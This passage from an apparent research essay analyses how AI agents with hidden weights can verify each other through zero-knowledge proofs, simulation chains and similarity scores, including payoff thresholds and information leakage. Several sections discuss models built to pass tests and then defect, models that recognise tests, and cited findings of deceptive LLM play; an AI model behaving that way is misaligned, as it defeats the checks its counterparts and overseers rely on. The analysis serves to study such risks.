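These are two ordinary proofs of inference about inputs that everyone knows beforehand, so neither owner has to wait for the other. The public program checks both owners' proofs. If all are valid, it shows "verified" to both models, and both cooperate. If any proof fails, it must show "unverified" to both. Otherwise an agent whose own proof failed could cooperate with one that defects, and get a payoff of 0.

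Today's proof systems can therefore express "cooperates if shown such a proof" for a single game with fixed wording. With FlashProve, each owner's two proofs would take about two minutes and cost about 8 cents. The owners can use different tests, as long as each model passes the other owner's.

The closest existing work is a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other side's. This condition is weaker than FairBot's. They showed that the program cooperates with FairBot, and Oesterheld showed that it also cooperates with PrudentBot and the simulating program.

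The "unverified" half is much easier to prove here than it is for programs that search for proofs. PrudentBot also has to prove that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. If the opponent is searching for a proof, PrudentBot must show that the search fails. Duclaux and colleagues found that a certificate of this failure may have to be longer than the proofs the search covers, and whether it fits within the same length limit depends on an open problem in logic. A model that only reads the word "unverified" doesn't search for anything, so one run is enough to show what it does.

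The construction stops working when the agents negotiate first, because the input then includes their whole conversation. The other side has to use random challenges instead.

### Passing results back and forth

The simulating program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. A's owner can't run B's model if the weights are hidden, but B's owner can run it and pass on the result with a proof. The chain then grows from the bottom up:

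1. The first result is "cooperate", without running any model.
2. One owner runs its model on the input "the other side chose to cooperate" and passes on the answer with a proof of inference.
3. The other owner does the same with that answer, and the two continue to take turns.
4. The last answer in the chain is the action.

With ε = 0.1, a chain has ten results on average, and all but the first need a model run and a proof. Each agent's action needs its own chain, so the owners have to make about 18 proofs between them. They can run the models first and prove the results afterwards, so FlashProve could prove one owner's nine runs in a single batch, in less than four minutes and for about 15 cents. About one chain in fourteen would be too long for one batch.

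Critch and colleagues argue that agents that verify each other can use less computation than agents that simulate each other. This seems to hold here too, because the verified-or-unverified design needs only two proofs from each owner.

However, passing results on can save a lot of work compared with real simulation. Cooper and colleagues generalised the simulating program so that it can respond to all the earlier rounds instead of only the last one. Each program it simulates starts its own simulations. With two players and nine earlier rounds, a program that stored no results would carry out 3⁹ = 19,683 runs to choose one action, while owners who share each proven result need only 19 runs.

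Cooper and colleagues focused mainly on games with more than two players. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, while player 1 can punish one of them. If all three cooperate, everyone gets 6. To keep this stable, player 1 must know which of the others defected first, but the original program can't reliably simulate both. Each simulation would start nearly two more on average when ε is small, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared sequence of random numbers that gives all the programs the same simulation depth. Their programs can then sustain any outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives each player more than its threat point. They also prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can do this in every game. A public lottery could supply the shared numbers for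 agents with hidden weights.

In all these designs, a model must not be able to tell a rehearsal from the real decision. According to Cooper and colleagues, a simulated program can't tell because it doesn't know how many rounds come after its own. But if the lottery fixed the length of the chain in advance, an owner that runs its own model would know which run was the last and might find a way to signal this in the input. The lottery should therefore take place after each round. With probability ε, the choices just made count as real, and otherwise the chain continues. Nobody can then prepare a model to behave differently in the run that counts.

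### How reliable the check has to be

Suppose A's agent cooperates whenever B's proof is valid, and B's owner is considering a model built to pass the check and then defect. The false acceptance rate q is the probability that such a model satisfies the property being proved. The model earns T if it passes and P if it doesn't, so its average payoff is

qT + (1 − q)P = 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

An honest model earns R = 3. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

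q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The check can miss half of all cheats and still keep cooperation stable. The condition has the same form as the limit on ε in Oesterheld's note, where T is 4 and the limit is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3. In both cases, there is some chance that the other agent cooperates with an agent that always defects.

The cost of a proof doesn't affect this condition, because an honest owner and a cheat both have to make one, but it does affect whether an owner takes part. An owner gets 1 without a proof, because the other player defects, and 3 − c with a proof that costs c. Taking part is therefore worthwhile if c is less than R − P = 2. If one unit of payoff is worth a dollar, $2 covers almost 50 one-word proofs.

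The limit on q depends heavily on how tempting it is to defect. The limit is 2/3 in the earlier asset trade, where the payoffs are $4,000, $3,000, $1,000 and nothing. In the game where defecting on a cooperator pays 5, raising that payoff to 101 would lower the limit to 2%.

The limit is also lower if honest models sometimes fail. Let u be the probability that an honest model fails the check, and suppose that both agents defect if either fails. Two honest models then earn 1 + 2(1 − u)² each on average, while a cheat facing an honest model earns 1 + 4q(1 − u). Cheating doesn't pay if

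q ≤ (1 − u)/2.

If one honest model in ten fails the test, q can be no higher than 0.45, and a proof is worth at most 1.62 instead of 2. A stricter test may catch more cheats but still do more harm than good if it also fails many honest models.

Cryptographers set far stricter limits than these. A cheat can pass the check by forging a proof of a false statement, or by proving a true statement about a model that will still defect. Sable's soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ puts the chance of a forgery at about one in 10³¹ per attempt. Reducing it further would not help cooperation, because q could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

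### Tests that the model can recognise

The limit of 1/2 applies to a model that is certain to defect in the real game. An owner could instead train a model to defect only in a share p of all situations and hope that the tests miss them. Suppose a lottery draws n test situations and the real one from the same pool, and that the model has no way to tell them apart. The model passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes, it earns 3 + 2p on average, and otherwise it earns 1. Its overall average is

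1 + (1 − p)ⁿ(2 + 2p).

With n = 1, this equals 3 − 2p², which is below the honest payoff of 3 for any p above zero, so a single random test is enough. For other payoffs, the number of tests needed is (T − R)/(R − P), rounded up, so 49 tests would be enough even if T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, were 101.

One test is far fewer than the 300 proofs needed to show that a model defects in less than 1% of situations. The 300 proofs are meant to convince someone who knows nothing about the owner's motives. One test is enough here because the owner is assumed to want the highest payoff, and would lose more by failing the test than it could gain by defecting. A careless owner, or one that wanted to harm the other side, might not be deterred.

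If the model can recognise a test, more tests don't help, because a model that cooperates in every test and defects in every real game has q = 1 however many tests the lottery draws. It earns 5 against an honest agent, which gets 0. Once owners can build such models, nobody has a reason to cooperate with a model that passes, and mutual defection is the only stable outcome. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues described earlier covers this case, in which players can switch to defection without the opponent seeing any difference.

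Duclaux and colleagues also describe a version of FairBot that works with incomplete information. It considers each program that its opponent might be, looks for a proof that this program would cooperate, and cooperates if enough of them would. Unlike with the original, a defector can exploit this version, because its proofs, though correct, may not cover its actual opponent. An agent that relies on a valid zero-knowledge proof can be exploited in the same way if the proof is about situations that differ from the real one.

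As the password example showed, an owner that controls any part of the real input can easily build such a model. There is also some evidence that models can behave this way without a dishonest owner. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models played games using programs the other side could inspect, and some of their behaviour was still deceptive.

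Drawing the lottery after each round avoids this problem, because nothing distinguishes a test from the real game during the run. But this works only if nothing irreversible happens before the draw. For example, a company can't test handing over its customer data, because the other side would then have the data.

### Whether cooperation would spread

Even if q is well below 1/2, mutual defection is also stable, because an honest model among cheats does worse than they do. Suppose a share h of all agents are honest and the rest are cheats that pass with probability q. An honest agent earns 3 against another honest one and 1 − q on average against a cheat. A cheat earns 1 + 4q against an honest agent and 1 against another cheat. Honest agents do better on average if

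h > q/(2 − 3q).

| False acceptance rate q | Share of honest agents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

So a check that barely meets the limit of 1/2 is of little use in practice. Cooperation could survive if nearly everyone were already honest, but it couldn't become established otherwise.

For readable programs, which correspond to q = 0, Duclaux and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation with eight programs, including a bounded FairBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. A program's share of the population grew whenever it earned more than the average. From every random starting mix they tried, the population ended up cooperating fully, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. The result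 held up fairly well when they changed the assumptions. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. These were short programs that could read each other completely, so the simulation is at best an upper bound on what proofs about hidden weights could achieve.

Neural networks also change differently from a population of fixed programs, because training adjusts their weights in many small steps. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players who choose lists of numbers, such as weights, and whose actions can depend on both players' numbers. The paper derives an exact threshold at which selfish training switches from defection towards cooperation. For neural networks, whether training moves towards cooperation depends on how strongly a player's weights affect the other player's action compared with its own.

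The payoffs used here show why there is a threshold. Let x be the probability that a player cooperates and y the probability that the other does. The player's average payoff is

1 − x + 4y − xy.

Suppose a small change in a model's weights raises its probability of cooperating by some amount and the other agent's by k times as much. Near mutual defection, the change raises the model's expected payoff if k is above 1/4. Near mutual cooperation, k has to be above 2/3, because there is more to gain by defecting. If the other agent sees only whether a proof is valid, most small changes in the weights don't affect what it sees, so k is zero and training pushes the model towards defection until it starts to fail the check. A proven score would probably work better than a pass or fail, since the other agent could then cooperate a little more often as the score rose.

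### Could an escrow program simply enforce the deal?

An escrow program that can demand proofs can often secure cooperation without them. If it swaps the two assets in the earlier trade only when both have arrived, neither owner can end up with nothing, whatever models they use and even if they use none.

The same objection applies to the chain of runs. The owners could type in their choices by hand, without proving anything about weights, if an escrow program draws the lottery after each round and carries out only the last round's choices. Suppose each owner copies the other's previous choice. An owner that defects once gains 2 if the chain ends in that round. If the chain ends in the next round instead, it loses 3, because it then cooperates with a defector. The second case is 1 − ε times as likely as the first, so defecting brings no net gain on average if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε). This means ε can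 be at most 1/3, the same limit as for the simulating program.

The objection holds for most simple exchanges. If a program can identify the correct action, it can enforce that action directly. If no program controls the action, a proof doesn't stop the owner from cheating. Proofs about weights are useful only when a program can block an action but can't determine whether it is the correct one.

This can happen when nobody can list the right actions in advance. Suppose two companies share a computing cluster, and each company's agent decides which of the other's urgent requests to grant. Granting every request would invite abuse, and a limit of ten a day would fail in an emergency. But an escrow program can require that every decision come from a model both companies have tested, without specifying what the model decides. The companies still face the problem of q, since a model that granted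 reasonable requests in the tests might refuse them later.

Proofs are also useful when the rule itself has to stay secret. An ordinary escrow program has to contain the rule that it enforces, and on a public blockchain anyone could read it. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how someone can be bound by a rule that nobody else ever sees. They recall how Goethe once tried to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem by leaving a secret minimum price with his lawyer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much. Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs:

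1. The owner of the rule publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, along with a proof that the rule has certain agreed properties.
2. The other side makes its offer.
3. The owner announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rule.

In their simplest example, the rule is a seller's price. The seller writes the price in binary and commits to each digit separately, using a random power of one public number, g, for a 0 and of another, h, for a 1. With g = 2 and h = 3, again modulo 23, the number 9 could be 2⁵ or 3², so the buyer can't tell which digit it represents. The seller could also change the digit later with a modulus this small, but with a large one, finding two such powers is infeasible, so the seller is bound to the price. If the buyer's offer is too low, the buyer learns only that it is too low.

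In a negotiation, an agent could use the same method to prove that it always accepts an equal split and that each answer follows from the rule it committed to, without revealing the lowest share it would take. In an earlier version of the paper, players could also commit to hidden strategies and prove only selected facts about them. That is the closest thing in this literature to an agent that cooperates conditionally while keeping its strategy hidden.

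These proofs don't remove the need for enforcement. In Canetti and colleagues' protocol, a cheat becomes known "and hence punishable", but someone else has to do the punishing. An escrow program could enforce the rule automatically by refusing any outcome that lacks a valid proof, while the proof keeps the rule secret.

The method works for any property that has a formal proof of reasonable length. Canetti and colleagues consider this a minor restriction, arguing that a designer who knows a rule has some property must have a proof of it. That argument is reasonable for a pricing rule but not for a large neural network, whose owner usually believes it is cooperative because it has done well in tests. Canetti and colleagues also exclude cases where someone has to judge whether a rule respects the spirit of a law, which no formal statement can capture.

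The owner of an agent could therefore use a language model for the conversation and leave the final decision to a short secret rule. A formal proof can cover every input to such a rule, so q would be zero for the property as written. The proofs would also take very little computation, since Canetti and colleagues say their examples could run on a smartwatch. But a short rule that can compare an offer with a secret number can't judge whether an unexpected request is reasonable, so the companies with the shared cluster would still need the model, and some way to keep it from recognising their tests.

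## How little can agents reveal and still cooperate?

In the verified-or-unverified design, each model learns only whether the other is verified, and that is enough for both to cooperate. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues implies that cooperation depends on whether a player can switch to defection unseen. A one-word label can support cooperation if it would change after such a switch, while a long description of the model's architecture can't, because it would stay the same. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to a principle from the economics of employment, that an extra signal improves a contract only if it carries new information about what the employee did. In their simulations, more transparency led to more cooperation, but they leave open whether this holds in general.

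### One number for how much two agents differ

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study agents that see only one number about each other. Each owner submits a policy, a rule that turns this number into an action. The number measures how differently the two policies make the decision, usually with some random noise added. An agent can use it to cooperate with similar agents and defect against the rest.

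The asset trade described earlier has the same payoffs as one of the paper's examples. An agent that sends its asset gives the other owner $3,000, and an agent that keeps it gives its own owner $1,000. Suppose each agent sends its asset if the number it sees is no higher than a threshold set by its policy. That number is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so both agents always send and each owner gets $3,000.

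Now suppose the first owner lowers its agent's threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The gap is 0.25, so the first agent sends only if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. The second agent, whose threshold is still 1, sends 75% of the time. The first owner now averages 0.75 × $3,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $2,750, which is $250 less than before.

It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to set their thresholds at 1, or at any other shared value between 0 and 1. At 0.5, each agent sends half the time and each owner averages only $2,000. If both thresholds are zero or lower, both agents always defect, which is also stable. How often the agents can cooperate also depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and an asset is worth only twice as much to the other owner, they can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

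With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same scheme fails, because lowering the threshold to 0.75 raises the owner's average from 3 to 3.125. A lower threshold increases the defection rate of the owner's agent twice as much as it increases the other agent's. The k of the previous section is therefore 1/2, but it has to be above 2/3 for full cooperation to be stable. A more sensitive measure would solve this. For example, if the number counted the gap between the thresholds three times, k would be 3/4.

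Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any outcome giving all players more than their threat points can be an equilibrium, given a suitable measure of difference between policies. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both owners submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. One bit can therefore support the same cooperative outcomes as readable source code, but somebody has to examine both policies to compute it.

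Readable code also allows the lopsided outcomes from the first section, but a more natural measure can avoid them in some games. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for identical policies, and reveals little about policies that are very different. Then in symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, such as the asset trade, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. If one player got less, it could do better by copying the other's policy.

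### Can agents learn to use the number?

To test whether neural networks could find these equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues made the actions more complicated. Each network had to produce a mathematical function, and its payoff depended on how close both networks' functions were to one representing cooperation and another representing defection. Full cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1, and full defection gave each −5. The two networks took turns training, each learning the best reply to the other.

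All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. In another 28 runs, each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against random networks. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, slightly more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. However, the networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage and then unlearned some of that cooperation. They had also practised only against copies and random networks, which may not prepare them for a competent opponent that tries to exploit them.

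Language models can respond to a similarity score without special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, but never at 100%.

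Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With a score s and the payoffs used here, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3s and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperation looks better when s is above one third. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, but causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by looking at the owners, who choose policies before the score is computed, so their choices affect it.

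The language models were also far too trusting. Kundu and colleagues told them which test the score supposedly came from, but this made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even cooperated based on scores from coin tosses and die rolls. An owner could exploit such an agent with a model that answers personality questions as other models do and then defects. Kundu and colleagues caution against using scores that nobody can verify, and proofs might make such scores verifiable.

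### Measuring the similarity of two hidden models

The number has to measure how similarly the models behave, rather than how similar their weights are. If a developer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, but its list of weights is different. A comparison of weights would penalise this harmless change, and it could miss a small change in the weights that turns cooperation into defection. It also can't be applied to two models with different architectures.

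Oesterheld and colleagues measure the average distance between the two networks' outputs on random inputs. Those inputs include possible values of the similarity score, so the comparison covers how each network would react to a similar or a dissimilar opponent. Two owners could do the same by agreeing on a pool of games with a blank for the similarity score and testing their models with different scores filled in. Neither model needs to know the real score during the tests, so calculating it this way isn't circular.

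Kundu and colleagues used 150 questions from each test to compare models. If two owners used 150 games with one-word answers, each would need seven FlashProve batches, taking 26 minutes and costing about $1.08 at the rental price assumed earlier. If the models agreed in 90% of the games, that figure would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Trying five different scores in every blank would raise the time to about two hours and the cost to $5 per owner.

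With proofs of inference alone, each side would see all of the other's answers. To hide them, each owner could commit to its answers and prove that they came from the committed model. The owners could then count the matches with secure two-party computation, which calculates a result from two secrets without either side seeing the other's. This should be fairly quick, because the joint calculation would involve only 150 short answers from each side, not the billions of weights. Nobody seems to have built such a system for this purpose.

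Even the final score can reveal a lot. Each owner knows its own model's answers, so it can work out from a score of 100% every answer the other model gave. Reporting only whether the score is above an agreed level would reveal less. As with any test, a model that recognises the test games could match the other model perfectly in them and then defect in the real game.

### Revealing a secret only to a partner that can't exploit it

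Sometimes knowing that the other side will cooperate isn't enough, because the right agreement depends on facts that only one side knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse this case with programs that read each other, then decide which action to take and whether to disclose their owners' private information.

They prove that a set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. First, some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's private information, must produce those payoffs. Second, each player, given its private information, must expect at least as much as it would get if the others punished it while keeping their own information secret from it. To achieve these payoffs, each player uses a program that discloses all its information and follows the plan if every other player uses the agreed program. If a player uses a different program, the others' programs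 disclose nothing to that player and punish it.

The theorem assumes that players can't disclose anything false, that their programs bind them, that they start from the same beliefs about each other's secrets, and that they share a source of random numbers. If players could only make unproven claims, the plan would also have to avoid giving anyone a reason to lie, which would rule out many good agreements.

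*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives formulas for the example of the two countries and the hidden weak point. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. Country 2 wins with probability 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, and country 1 thinks the two cases are equally likely. Country 2 expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war if it is strong and 30 − 10 = 20 if it is weak, so these are the lowest offers it would accept in each case.

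If country 1 offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak and expects 30 − 10 = 20 from a war when country 2 is strong, an average of 50. So it offers 20, and country 2 fights if it is strong. A sneak attack on the weak point would gain country 1 another 10, and country 2 would lose 20. If country 1 attacked the wrong place, it would lose 15, so it won't guess between the two possible places. The table shows what happens when country 2 is strong.

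| What country 2 reveals | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so there is a war | 20 | 60 |
| Everything, so country 1 offers 60 and attacks the weak point | 50 | 40 |
| Everything, but only to a program bound to offer 70 and not attack | 30 | 70 |
| A proof of its strength alone, so country 1 offers 60 | 40 | 60 |

Country 2 won't reveal everything unconditionally, because it would end up with 40 instead of 60. Conditional disclosure leaves both countries better off than a war would.

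DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that behave this way. Like the simulating program, these have a small probability ε of cooperating or disclosing without checking, which makes them slightly exploitable. By deviating, a player can gain at most (1/(1 − ε)² − 1) times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff for ε = 0.01 and 11% for ε = 0.05.

### Where a proof can replace disclosure

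A zero-knowledge proof can perform the step in the last row of the table. Country 2 proves that it is strong and keeps its weak point secret, so country 1 has no reason to attack and doesn't need to be prevented from doing so. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that conditional disclosure is unnecessary in this example if a player can reveal part of its information and withhold the rest. They expect that AI agents whose networks have no cleanly separated parts will also be unable to reveal one part without exposing the rest.

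However, country 2 gains nothing by giving the proof. Once country 1 knows the truth, it offers only 60, the same as country 2 would get from fighting, and keeps the whole gain from peace. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games of this kind, in which a player gains nothing from letting the other side learn everything. Country 2 would have a reason to give the proof only if country 1 made a binding promise of a better offer in advance. A proof can't make that promise binding, but a program that controls the territory could, as an escrow program could in a trade.

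A proof also can't show that the figure for the army's strength is true. An inspector trusted by both sides would have to sign it, as with the bank records in the source-integrity gap. If the secret is a fact about committed weights, such as the model's answer in a particular game, the agents don't need an inspector.

Some agreements depend on both agents' secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two firms that bid for an item and pay their bids whether they win or lose. Suppose the item is worth 80 to one firm and 60 to the other, and each knows only that the other's value lies between 0 and 100. In equilibrium they bid 32 and 18, so the winner gains 48 and the loser loses 18. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value could win with a token bid and gain almost 80, while the other would pay nothing. Averaged over the possible values, both firms do better. But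 neither firm can prove alone that its value is higher, because it doesn't know the other's value. One firm has to reveal its value to the other, or they have to compare values in a joint calculation.

### What a series of true answers gives away

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals whether its claim is true, and another agent can combine several of these answers to learn more. Suppose an agent's threshold for giving in to threats is one of 1,024 levels, and another agent may ask for proof of whether the threshold is above any level it chooses. If the threshold is level 600, the answers to "above 512?", "above 768?" and "above 640?" are yes, no and no, which leaves only levels 513 to 640. Each answer halves the number of possible levels, so seven more questions identify the exact one.

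An extortioner may need only three of the ten true answers to make a threat profitable. In the earlier example, a threat of size h cost h/10 to make, the demand was 100, and no threat was profitable as long as the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 2,000. Suppose the threshold is 600 and the extortioner learns that it is below 1,000, then that it is above 500, and then that it is below 750. After the first two answers, the best possible threat only breaks even. After the third, a threat of size 750 costs 75 and is certain to bring in 100.

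The more predictable an answer is, the less it reveals. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no carries one bit of information. If 95% of agents would answer yes, the answer carries 0.29 bits on average, and a yes carries only 0.07. A score out of 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits. Proving a claim that nearly every honest agent can prove, such as that it cooperates with verified partners, therefore reveals little about a particular honest agent, but it still distinguishes that agent from those that can't prove the claim.

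### What a refusal reveals

Refusing to answer doesn't necessarily keep the secret. As described in the first section, agents with favourable facts prove them, which makes the silent ones look worse. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

Suppose there are five equally common kinds of agent, which cooperate in 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of games. A company offers each agent a contract worth $1 for every percentage point of cooperation it expects from that agent. If no agent proves anything, the company expects 60% and offers everyone $60. The two best kinds can get more by proving their rates, so they do. The remaining three average 40%, so the company now offers silent agents $40, which gives the agents at 60% a reason to prove their rate too. That leaves an average of 30%, so the agents at 40% also prove theirs. Only the agents at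 20% stay silent, so the company can infer their rate without a proof.

The process can stop early if proofs are expensive. If each proof costs $15, the agents at 40% would gain only $10 by proving their rate, so they stay silent along with those at 20%. But at the $1.08 calculated above for 150 answers, every kind of agent except the worst would still give a proof. Cost is therefore a good reason to stay silent only when the contract is small or the proof is unusually expensive.

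A better excuse for not giving a proof is that many honest agents can't produce one. An agent that rents its model from a provider doesn't have the weights, so only the provider could prove anything about them. Suppose half of each kind of agent is in this position, and the company dealing with them can't tell which. If proofs are free, agents that can prove they cooperate 100%, 80% or 60% of the time still do so, but those that cooperate 40% or 20% of the time can stay silent and look the same as agents that can't give a proof. Silent agents then cooperate 51% of the time on average, so the company offers them $51. This protection would disappear if model providers began to offer proofs to all their customers.

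Unravelling can also fail when proofs are free and everyone can make them. In equilibrium, the two firms in the auction can both keep their values secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result that full unravelling is guaranteed if no cycle exists among types that want to pass for one another. Threat thresholds form no cycle, because every agent wants the other side to think its threshold is higher. The location of country 2's weak point does form a cycle, because country 2 wants country 1 to believe the weak point is in the south when it is in the north, and in the north when it is in the south. Neither location is therefore one that country 2 would want to prove.

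Zero-knowledge proofs can therefore leave a weak country worse off. When country 2 can only reveal everything or nothing, it might refuse just to protect its weak point. Once it can prove its strength separately, a refusal suggests weakness. If country 1 had started out 80% sure that country 2 was strong, then without such proofs it would have offered 60 to be safe, even to a weak country 2. If strong countries begin to prove their strength, a weak one gets only 20. *From Design to Disclosure* similarly finds that in some equilibria a player is worse off than if it couldn't prove anything.

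### Agreeing on the questions beforehand

An owner can limit both kinds of leakage by settling the list of questions before anyone asks for a proof. The questions should be about what the model does in the game at hand, and most honest models should be able to pass them. The owner should leave out questions about threats, reserve prices or how long the model deliberates. It should refuse to answer anything not on the list, much as intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny a report. It should refuse even when the true answer would help, because a refusal reveals information unless agents with good answers refuse as well.

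An agreed list of permitted claims is hard to maintain, because an agent with a very high threshold always has a reason to prove it. The owners could bind themselves to the list with deposits. Anyone who received a proof of an unlisted claim could submit it to an escrow program and collect the deposit of the owner that made the proof. Advance agreement isn't always necessary. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a player that discloses voluntarily can do as well as one bound in advance to a rule for what it reveals. But that outcome is only one possible equilibrium, and a binding list can exclude the worse ones.

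When several conditions matter, the owner should prove all of them in a single claim. A successful proof tells the other side as much as separate proofs would, but if the model fails one condition, the other side sees only that there is no proof and can't tell which condition failed. Pass-or-fail claims are also safer than scores, although a score may make it easier to train agents to cooperate.

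The limit on questions should apply to the model, not to each partner, because ten partners that ask one question each can pool their answers and locate the threshold as precisely as one partner that asks ten. An owner therefore needs a record of everything it has proved about a model, including proofs under earlier weight commitments, because a new commitment to the same weights doesn't change the secrets in them.

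Finally, the two sides can apply conditional disclosure to the proofs. If A proves its claim first, B can learn the answer and leave without proving anything. To prevent this, both can send their proofs to the public program from the verified-or-unverified design, run inside a trusted execution environment that releases only the combined result. If B sends no valid proof, the result is "unverified" whatever A sent, so B learns nothing about A.
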